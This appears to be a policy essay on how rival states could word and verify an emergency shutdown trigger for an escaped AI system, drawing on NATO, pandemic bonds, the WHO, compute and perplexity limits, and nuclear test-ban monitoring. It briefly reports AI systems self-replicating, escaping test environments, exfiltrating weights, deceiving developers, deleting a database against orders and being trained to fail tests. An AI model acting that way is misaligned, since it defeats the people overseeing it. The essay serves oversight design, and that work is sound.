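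Supporters of the vague wording can cite American Heritage's *NATO’s Nativity* (1998), which suggests that flexible provisions may explain how the alliance survived such large changes in the world. A stricter text might never have passed the Senate. An unpublished threshold also gives an enemy no clear line to stay just below.

An enemy can choose attacks that some NATO members will call an armed attack and others will not, then try to sway the doubters while the North Atlantic Council talks. Members can also weaken the Article 5 promise themselves. Daalder (2026), in *This is How NATO Dies*, describes a Pentagon questionnaire asking each ally whether it has been "publicly supportive" of President Trump's foreign policy, and hinting that the answer will affect which American forces stay in Europe. Daalder thinks this divides the allies and could destroy NATO. Charles Kupchan, in *Why NATO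 and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), expects growing defence budgets and shared interests to hold the alliance together. Neither bases his forecast on the wording of Article 5.

Ambiguity has suited NATO because its members share an outside enemy and their promise mainly has to deter that enemy. States A and B are rivals, and their agreement might not deter an escaped AI system. A vague clause would help them reach an agreement, but it would give them little guidance when they had to act.

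### Troops as a tripwire

The United States also tried to make its promise believable by stationing soldiers where an attack would kill them. Its 7,000 troops in West Berlin, a city surrounded by communist East Germany, could not stop the Soviet army. But Thomas Schelling argued in 1966 that if they were killed, no American government could stay out of the war. A force like this, too small to change the local balance of power, is called a tripwire. Political pressure after its soldiers are killed is meant to make the response nearly automatic.

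*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) argues that tripwire forces do little to deter attacks. A country does not always go to war when its soldiers are killed. By October 1941 German submarines had attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States eventually withdrew after losing peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. An attacker might also win before help arrives. In a 2016 war game by RAND, an American research institute, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours.

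Reiter and Poast also reinterpret the most famous success, the garrison in West Berlin. They conclude that it had no attack to deter, because Soviet and East German archives contain no discussion of invading the city. They also argue that a substantial American force in Korea deterred the North from invading in 1949, but that the small one there in 1950 did not.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. The Soviet leaders may have had no invasion plan partly because the garrison was there, and other things changed in Korea between 1949 and 1950 besides the number of American troops. Survey results are mixed on whether casualties make the public more willing to fight. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) found that American forces on an ally's territory strengthened deterrence, while forces nearby were associated with more deterrence failures. But it measured where American strength was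 located, which does not show whether a token force is enough. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism can make even a small force bind the country that sent it.

Reiter and Poast's practical advice to send forces that can affect the outcome has a parallel in an AI agreement. Suppose A and B post engineers at each other's data centres. Engineers who can help to cut the power after a breach can affect the outcome, whereas engineers who can only report the breach are a tripwire, and their government may still decide to do nothing.

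### Stock-market circuit breakers

A stock exchange can use a circuit breaker without political pressure because it has announced the rule beforehand and applies it at once. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day the previous October. Under today's rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7 percent rule stopped trading on four days, and the fall did not reach 13 percent on any of them.

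China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt at 5 percent and closure for the day at 7 percent. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading. On 7 January prices fell 5 percent within about 15 minutes. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent in a minute or two. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors sell faster as a halt approaches because they fear being unable to sell once it begins. Hui Chen and colleagues later modeled this effect mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, a breaker makes prices more likely to hit the threshold once they are near it. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the small gap between the two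 thresholds gave anyone who had missed the first chance to sell a strong reason to hurry.

A published threshold for AI could cause a similar rush. A company that saw a compulsory pause coming might hurry to finish training a model or copy it to servers outside the agreement. It would have less reason to do so if the first pause were short and the second threshold far away.

### When nobody knows what kind of emergency it is

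Gruetzemacher's models for responding to a loss of control include market halts and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. He distinguishes accidental from adversarial cases. An accidental case might involve many AI agents competing for electricity or money too fast for people to intervene. Cutting the links between the systems stops the trouble, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are quick to reset. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. He recommends deliberate escalation for these cases. Higher officials would authorise each harsher step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

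Both approaches have three classes of severity. Class 0 measures affect a single facility at most. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, such as a cloud region or part of a network. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, including power supplies, and could harm billions of people. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false trigger would be so destructive. He makes an exception for extreme cases in which people can no longer carry out the response themselves.

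However, States A and B would not know at first which case they were facing. Gruetzemacher acknowledges some overlap between the cases, and two of his scenarios show how it could cause problems. In one, deeply embedded AI systems coordinate in a way that looks like an attack, although none of them intends one. In the other, a capable AI system has just escaped but still depends on servers that its operators can identify. This is the best moment to stop it, but his framework calls for step-by-step authorisation because the case is adversarial.

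If the two states mistook an escape for an accident, the breaker might reset and let the system out again. Mistaking an accident for an escape could let the failure spread while officials sought permission to act.

They could avoid the main drawbacks of both approaches by combining them. A limited shutdown would begin automatically, as if the event were an accident, but inspectors would have to clear each site before it reopened, as if it were an attack. A harmless software fault might then close a data centre for days, which is tolerable for one building but not for a national power grid. Cutting power in both countries at once would also help with A's suspicion that B had staged the incident, because B would lose computing capacity too.

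If the breaker is automatic, a rival or an AI system could set it off on purpose. Faulty sensors could also set it off by accident, just as they have caused false alarms in nuclear warning systems.

### Rules built into chips

The most automatic arrangement would put the rule inside the hardware. In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each device with an AI chip would also contain a tamper-protected "guarantee processor" that could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it could do next. If two states had agreed on a maximum size for training runs, for example, these processors could prevent their chips from exceeding it.

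Rivals would need to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each design one, and every device would contain both. If the two processors disagreed, the device would lock. They also propose nested protective enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They are wary of letting one side design the only processor for the other's chips, because a hidden flaw might let the designing side switch those chips off.

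Inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand and somebody had tampered with *n* of them, the chance of including at least one tampered device would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is 63 percent for a thousand devices, but only about 10 percent for a hundred and 0.1 percent for one. The sample therefore works best against cheating on a large scale. Stealing a powerful model might require tampering with only one device, so Aarne and Petrie add other safeguards, such as guarding factories and shipping devices in tamper-evident packaging. States would also have to register AI chips that lack the mechanism.

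If the rules were built into the chips, a faction could not stall the response by pressuring a minister during the emergency. It would have to influence the rules beforehand, or influence the people who update them and make the hardware. But the chips would apply the rules even in an emergency that the people who wrote the rules had not foreseen.

### Matching automaticity to cost

A simple calculation shows how the cost of an action affects how automatic it should be. Suppose that an alarm has a probability *p* of being real. If it is real, acting automatically prevents damage *D* that would occur while people deliberated. If it is false, acting automatically costs *F*. Automatic action is then better on average when

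p > F / (F + D)

The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Action | Cost if the alarm is false (*F*) | Damage from waiting if it is real (*D*) | Act automatically if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one data centre for an hour | 1 | 50 | 2 percent |
| Cut power to both states' large data centres for a day | 100 | 300 | 25 percent |
| Shut down a regional power grid | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 percent |

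An action's reversibility matters because *F* includes any harm that remains after the mistake is discovered. Restoring a hospital's power does not undo deaths caused by the outage, whereas a company can rerun an hour of lost computing.

If an adversary can persuade one faction to block a decision, waiting does as much harm as not responding at all. This raises *D* and strengthens the case for automatic action. But if the adversary can also fake the evidence, *p* falls and the case weakens. Rivals who expect manipulation therefore gain most from automatic action when the evidence is hard to fake and the action is easy to undo.

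On these figures, A and B could let equipment pause a single data centre on a weak warning. They could schedule the day-long shutdown for a fixed hour and let it go ahead unless both governments cancelled it. For the power grid, they would do better to leave the decision to ministers and require only that the ministers talk within the hour.

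## Writing an AI emergency trigger that rivals cannot plausibly dispute

How automatic a response can safely be depends on how often its alarms are real, which depends largely on how the parties word the trigger. Suppose States A and B agree to cut the power "if an AI system threatens human control". Both could easily sign that, but in an emergency B could argue that software on a few hundred servers threatens nobody, and A could not prove B wrong.

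A good trigger has to meet five requirements. It tracks the real danger, so that emergencies meet it and little else does. Every party can observe whether it has been met, including those that don't own the facility involved. Its wording leaves little to interpret. It is hard to game, both for a party that wants to set it off and for one that wants to prevent that. And it is met early enough for the response to work.

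These tests conflict. Everybody can see a blackout, but by then the damage is under way. Early signs, such as odd behaviour in a laboratory, reach only a few people, who may interpret them differently. A numerical threshold leaves little to interpret, but it is usually set on a proxy for the danger, and once it is published, each party knows exactly how far it can go without crossing it. Experts can disregard a misleading number, but the parties will then argue about the experts.

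Drafters who fear false triggers tend to add conditions, but each added condition makes the trigger more likely to fail in a real emergency. If a real emergency has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of five independent conditions, it will meet all five only 59 percent of the time. An adversary can also block the response by keeping just one condition unmet.

### Pandemic bonds and the trigger made of numbers

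In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to pay for the response to epidemics in poor countries. Investors received high interest, about 11 percentage points above a benchmark rate on the riskier class. In return they would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met conditions set out in the prospectus. For a coronavirus, those conditions were roughly these:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
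- there were at least 250 confirmed cases
- there were at least 250 confirmed deaths for a first payment, and 2,500 for the full amount
- at least two countries had 20 or more deaths each
- the number of cases was still growing, by a statistical test

An outside modelling firm, AIR Worldwide, did the calculation, so neither the bank nor the investors had to judge anything.

COVID-19 met the conditions on 31 March 2020, and the firm's finding became public on 17 April. The facility, which also included insurance contracts, then released $195.84 million to 64 of the world's poorest countries. By 31 March the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted more than 36,000 deaths and had been calling the outbreak a pandemic for almost three weeks. The 12-week condition alone ruled out any payment before the last week of March.

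The bonds paid nothing for an earlier Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020. They required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a handful of people died across the border in Uganda. The economist Olga Jonas, who had worked at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds were designed to fail in such an outbreak. In 2020 the bank abandoned its plans for a second issue.

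The bonds' terms were clear, so investors had little to argue about when they lost their money. But the timing was poor and, in the Ebola case, the trigger did not track the danger well. The bonds were also easier to game than they looked, since a government that tests few patients confirms few deaths. The bank had a good reason to write strict terms, because investors will not buy a bond with vague ones. Rivals in an AI agreement will have the same reason to write strict terms, and could also end up with a trigger that is clear but poorly timed and badly matched to the danger.

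### The WHO and the trigger made of judgement

The WHO relies on judgment, not a numerical threshold, to declare a global health emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an extraordinary event puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general decides after hearing from a committee of outside experts.

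The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, given what the committee's statement called the "restrictive and binary nature" of the declaration. The only choices were a full emergency or nothing. The committee met again on 30 January and advised a declaration, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made it that day. Confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818 in that week, though some of the increase came from testing catching up.

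Judgement was still about two months faster than the bonds. But critics accused the WHO of waiting out of deference to China, and that charge is hard to rebut when a decision rests on one official's opinion. In July 2022 the mpox committee leaned nine to six against declaring an emergency, and Tedros declared one anyway. That avoided a deadlock, but two rival states would be unlikely to give one person such power over their data centres.

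An independent panel reviewing the COVID-19 pandemic concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020. It also called that February a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. A declaration brings only recommendations, so a faster trigger might have changed little.

Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The phrase "high risk" lets the WHO act before the harm arrives, but someone has to judge what counts as high. Because the new level sits above the old one, it does not help a committee that thinks it is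 too early to declare a full emergency but irresponsible to say nothing.

### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is the obvious trigger for an AI agreement, but people define it differently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook for the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, reports and research papers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists several alternatives, including a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators".

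One of their examples shows how much these definitions differ. A coding assistant wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European wording, since the user could not reliably direct the system. It falls far short of the safety report's definition, because regaining control was simple. A state that wanted its rival's data centres shut down could cite the first text, and the rival could cite the second, without either having to lie.

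Stix and colleagues worry that alarms over small events will teach people to ignore the term "loss of control", so they propose three degrees of it. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions, and could estimate the economic cost of 12. The line between the first two degrees is a loss of about $1.4 billion, a figure they took from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation.

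The degrees would suit an agreement with graded responses, but the monetary threshold would make a poor trigger. Accountants add up losses afterwards, and a system that has copied itself to a thousand machines and is waiting has caused almost none. The method also uses the same estimate for how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to interrupt, so it cannot identify the events A and B most need to catch, which are those that have caused few losses so far but are hard to stop.

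The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar problem, because nobody knows that regaining control will be extremely costly until somebody has tried.

### Six candidate triggers

Drafters could instead choose something narrower that they expect to accompany loss of control or come before it. The grades below are rough judgements.

| Trigger | Tracks the danger | All can observe it | Little to interpret | Costly to game | Early enough |
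|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a limit | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Capability test results | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good |
| A model copying itself outside its developer's systems | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Serious incidents as the law defines them | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Physical harm | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| An expert panel's finding | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |

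Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The chips and power stations it requires are hard to hide, and more compute has usually meant more capable models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals for an international agreement start from a compute threshold. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as better methods produce equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency tripled every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years.

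Compute thresholds are already becoming outdated. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A trigger at 10²⁶, the level in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, would have missed these models, including some that advanced the frontier, if it counted each run separately. Some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months, but each revision reopens the bargaining that a fixed number was meant to settle.

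Capability tests measure what a model can do, which is closer to the danger. But Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that most become too easy within years or even months. A test can also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 a widely cited measure of the length of tasks AI can complete relied on 14 tasks in the range that mattered, all on publicly known topics. A company could have trained for them unintentionally. Under an emergency agreement, companies would instead be tempted to train their models to fail the tests.

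Even an honest test result may not settle whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. He suggests working backwards from a result that would convince sceptics, such as a controlled trial with real novices. Anthropic found that such trials took too long to keep up with new models.

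Self-copying is even closer to the emergency in the invented case, but copying alone is not alarming. Researchers at Fudan University reported in 2024 that two openly available models, set up as agents and told to replicate, made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. When anyone may download a model's files, most copies outside the developer's systems are legitimate. A trigger therefore has to define which copies are illegitimate, and someone has to be monitoring the machine where one appears.

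Legal definitions of serious incidents have the advantage of already existing. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". Loss of control qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also qualifies if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach (including one in which a model exfiltrates its own weights), and ten for a death.

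These laws are meant to help regulators learn from incidents, and their deadlines are reasonable for that purpose. But the laws are too slow to serve as emergency triggers, and the developer first decides whether it has anything to report. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, so that event would not have met California's definition of loss of control. Physical harm is the most visible sign, but it comes even later, and lawyers can dispute for years whether the software, its user or its manufacturer caused it.

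### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a different number, perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later his colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

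Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage piece by piece, and before each piece it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the piece that actually came next a probability of pᵢ, then over N pieces

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Take a passage of three pieces to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The log-perplexity is 0.92 and the perplexity about 2.5, so the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely options. Lower is better. Engineers also call the log-perplexity of a newly trained base model its "pretraining loss".

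OpenAI's figures put pretraining loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and near 0.76 for a later, unnamed model (Aubard, 2026, *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line through OpenAI's data on 13 models, measured on code the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the loss of today's best model would have lasted more than two years at the old pace but would last about four months at the new one. If negotiators misjudged the pace, models could pass the limit before the agreement was signed.

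Perplexity reflects better methods as well as bigger computers, which is why a commentator from METR quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is a better measure than compute alone. Perplexity also keeps falling after ordinary tests have become too easy.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his example that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would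 therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a developer can very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

A deliberately silly example from *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the second point. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but the first time a Z appears in the test passage, the model will have given it a probability of zero. Because perplexity is calculated from the logarithm of that probability, it becomes infinite, which is the worst possible score. An auditor would catch this at once but might miss a subtler version, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick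 or an honest improvement.

Pachocki had himself acknowledged that the measure neglects later training. He also listed the difficulty of comparing laboratories and of linking the number to specific dangers, and the uncertainty about how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as a first standard that a reasonable third party would apply and improve, though OpenAI names no such party in its proposal. Kaplan wants developers to also track overall ability after training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and AI's share of the research work deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures.

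They all discuss a speed limit, which companies can amend if it proves wrong. An emergency trigger has less room for error, and perplexity is a poor basis for one because an escaped model predicts text as well as it did before it escaped. Inspectors could use perplexity to decide which models to watch most closely.

### A pause that starts with safety institutes' findings

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that combines a compute threshold with a judgement about risk. Models trained above the threshold would have to undergo audits during development, in which government safety institutes or other public bodies would examine the models' internal workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the participating states would have to ensure that development paused. The institutes would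 also set and revise the threshold. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

The arrangement uses each kind of trigger where its faults do the least harm. If a compute threshold flags a harmless model, the developer faces an inspection rather than a shutdown. Experts with access to the model then decide whether to shut it down, because a decision based on compute alone would be wrong in this case.

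The treaty still leaves room for dispute over the most important point, which is when the duty to pause begins. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty begins only when they determine that it *does*. On the first day of a suspected emergency, they would probably not have reached either conclusion. A developer could argue that nobody had found an unacceptable risk, while its rival could argue that nobody had ruled one out. Britain's institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, so the institutes may be unsure in most cases. The treaty's drafters could close this gap by stating what happens when the institutes cannot tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk.

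The proposal also doesn't settle what happens when institutes disagree. For security reasons, each institute might have deep access only to its own country's models, so the others would have to accept its results. The American and British institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but their countries are allies. B's institute would be judging B's most valuable company, and A would have to trust its findings. Building a monitoring body that both sides trust is a separate problem from wording the trigger, but a trigger that consists of a finding won't work unless that problem is solved.

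### Conditions for ending the response

The parties also need a trigger for stopping, and drafters tend to neglect it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight arrangements on arms control and the environment and found none that set out the achievements that would end it. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave. He assumes a limit on training compute that the parties would raise in steps, and judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria: whether the condition captures the real level of risk, whether the parties can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether it has worked before. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His grades for six options are these:

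| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the text | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents for a time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
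| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The grade for incidents looks generous. Finke himself notes that someone who wanted the limits to stay could stage incidents, and that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user is to blame. Both problems make the condition hard to verify. He also thinks an incident-free period under restrictions is weak evidence that development would be safe without them.

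Progress in preparedness is the most accurate criterion, but nobody yet knows how to define it. A council of experts could judge the overall risk, but governments might not accept its view. If the council judged narrower questions, such as whether researchers can explain a model's outputs from its inner workings, it might declare success while other dangers remained.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the definition but applying the restrictions from the start, for five years. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a leading data centre, so members would have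 time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

If everyone knows in advance when the limits will lapse, developers can stockpile chips and methods, and lobbyists know which meeting to target. A known end date matters less for a one-day shutdown, which ends before anyone can prepare much. The danger in a shutdown that short is that one side keeps the other's sites offline by never declaring them clean. A and B could set a fixed end time for the short shutdown and use a condition like Finke's for any halt that lasts months.

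### Drafting a clause and answering the objections

Suppose A's lawyers bring this text to the first meeting:

> If an AI system escapes human control, both parties shall cut power for 24 hours to the data centres listed in the annex.

B objects that its engineers will call any escape a fault that they are dealing with. The parties would have to argue about whether the words "escapes" and "control" apply. They can instead require a demonstration, in which somebody takes responsibility for the software and switches it off. If nobody can do so within two hours, the condition holds, whatever the software's intentions. This test covers the subcontractor who may or may not have ordered the copies. It also covers a person whom the AI has paid to rent servers in his own name, because he has to stop the software even if he claims it as his.

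A now worries that B will demand demonstrations all year round and use them to interrupt A's industry or find its military systems. So the parties allow these demands only for software that a data centre's operator cannot trace to a customer whose identity it has checked. The clause exempts military sites, which leaves a gap, but neither government would sign without that exemption.

B's industry ministry asks whether one stray copy would stop work across the country for a day. The parties need a threshold, and the pandemic bonds are a warning against setting it too high. If the number of affected sites doubles every six hours, it grows from one to ten in about 20 hours and to a thousand in about 60. The parties agree to trigger the shutdown at ten sites. For a single copy, the operator disconnects the machines and its government tells the other government.

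Then A asks why it should shut down for an outbreak entirely in B. A strict two-country rule would repeat the Ebola mistake, since the best chance to stop the system may come when it has reached ten sites in B but has not yet crossed the border. The parties agree that a country with ten affected sites shuts down alone, while the other blocks network traffic from those sites and joins the shutdown once it finds a copy within its own borders.

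B points out that criminals run unauthorised software on other people's servers every day, and ten unrelated cases in three days would prove nothing, so the copies must be connected. But an escaped model could easily evade a requirement that the files match by altering itself. The drafters therefore have to allow some judgement, and they limit it to one question of fact, whether the copies share an origin or are communicating. Three engineers, one from each side and one from a third country, have four hours to answer, and agreement between two of them is enough. The parties leave forged logs to the rules on evidence.

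A's last worry is that B's inspectors will find reasons never to finish. The clause gives them 24 hours. After that, any site they have not inspected gets its power back but stays cut off from outside networks until they clear it.

The clause still does not cover a system that runs in its developer's own data centre, has a named person in charge, and obeys shutdown orders until one day it stops responding to them. Nothing in the clause applies because no copy has escaped. The parties could not find a sign of this failure that both would accept as grounds for a shutdown, so they settled for a duty to talk.

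> 1. When an operator finds a running AI model it cannot trace to a verified customer, it shall ask who is responsible. If no named person stops the model within two hours, the operator shall disconnect the machines, and its government shall inform the other party at once.
> 2. If this happens at ten sites within 72 hours, and two of the three appointed engineers find within four hours that the models share an origin or are communicating, each party with an affected site shall cut the power to its listed data centres at the next full hour, for 24 hours. A party with no affected site shall block traffic from the others, and shall join the shutdown if it finds an affected site.
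> 3. Inspectors shall examine each listed data centre during those 24 hours. A data centre they have not cleared by then shall regain power but not its outside network links. Any longer shutdown needs a new decision.
> 4. On any other evidence of danger from an AI system, either party may call a meeting, and the other shall attend within one hour.

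## Setting up monitoring that rival states both trust

The clause drafted for States A and B relies on server logs, and neither state has much reason to believe logs the other supplies. They need a monitoring body that collects evidence for both. The best working model is the body that monitors for nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The United States, Russia and China all host its stations, despite long periods of hostility between them.

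The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion but has never entered into force. To do so, it needs ratification by 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, Russia and China. The treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has built most of the monitoring system anyway.

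### How the test-ban network works

According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the finished system will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories across 89 countries. The stations use four technologies. At the end of 2025, 293 stations met the organisation's technical standards, and work had not started on 13 others.

| Technology | Planned stations | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
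| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive dust and, at 40 of the stations, radioactive gases |

Shock and sound waves show where something exploded, but a large chemical explosion can produce similar waves. Radioactive material can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, but it may take weeks to drift to a station, and material from an underground explosion may never escape.

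Each host country owns and runs its stations, but the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) requires it to let the organisation's Vienna staff check the equipment and communication links. A closed network of satellite and land links carries the readings to a data centre in Vienna, where software and then analysts turn them into lists of events. Every member state can get both the raw readings and the lists, so a government that distrusts the Vienna analysts can redo their work. It can also ask the centre to sort the events by criteria it chooses. Members can examine the analysis software too. According to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), experts from 25 national data centres were testing a new package that the United States had donated.

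North Korea never signed the treaty, yet the network detected all six of its nuclear tests. In October 2006, when only about 60 percent of the system was running, 22 stations recorded the first test and the CTBTO could place it within an area of 880 square kilometres. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected traces of radioactive xenon-133, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. In 2009, 61 stations narrowed the location of the second test to 265 square kilometres, but none detected xenon. In 2013, member states had the data before North Korea announced its third test, and stations in Japan and Russia later detected xenon.

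These were fairly easy cases, because North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests. They still show that the network can work without the tester's consent, since shock waves cross borders. A data centre gives off much less that a foreign sensor could detect.

### Twenty years of preparation by rival scientists

American and Soviet experts first tried to agree on how to monitor a nuclear test ban in the late 1950s. In 1959 they disagreed about whether instruments could detect and identify underground explosions. They interpreted the data largely along national lines, so their shared expertise was evidently not enough to produce agreement.

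A later attempt, the Group of Scientific Experts, went better. The disarmament conference in Geneva created it in July 1976, and it met for four weeks a year until 1996. *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Dahlman, 2013), written by one of the group's former chairmen, describes its work. By 1978 the group had settled on a basic design of more than 50 seismic stations, a data exchange and international data centres. It then spent most of its time testing that design. In late 1984, when Cold War relations were at a low point, 75 stations in 37 countries sent in readings, and experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed them. Most of the recorded events were ordinary earthquakes, so no government had to defend itself against the results. A United Nations document lists later participants from China, India, Pakistan and Iran as well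 as the two superpowers.

Scientists also worked together outside the official group. In September 1987, fourteen Americans and their Soviet colleagues set off three chemical explosions near the main Soviet nuclear test site to test how well nearby instruments recorded them. The official group's third large test began in 1995 with 60 countries and continued while the permanent system started up in Vienna.

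Dahlman credits the group's success to a long mandate, stable leadership (it had only two chairmen in 20 years) and a formal link to diplomats that committed nobody to negotiate. He is judging his own group, and the treaty also depended on the end of the Cold War, but the scientists had a tested design ready when the war ended. A and B could copy the earthquake exercises by asking engineers from both countries to trace ordinary server faults, or harmless programs that a referee had planted. They would have to finish in much less than 20 years.

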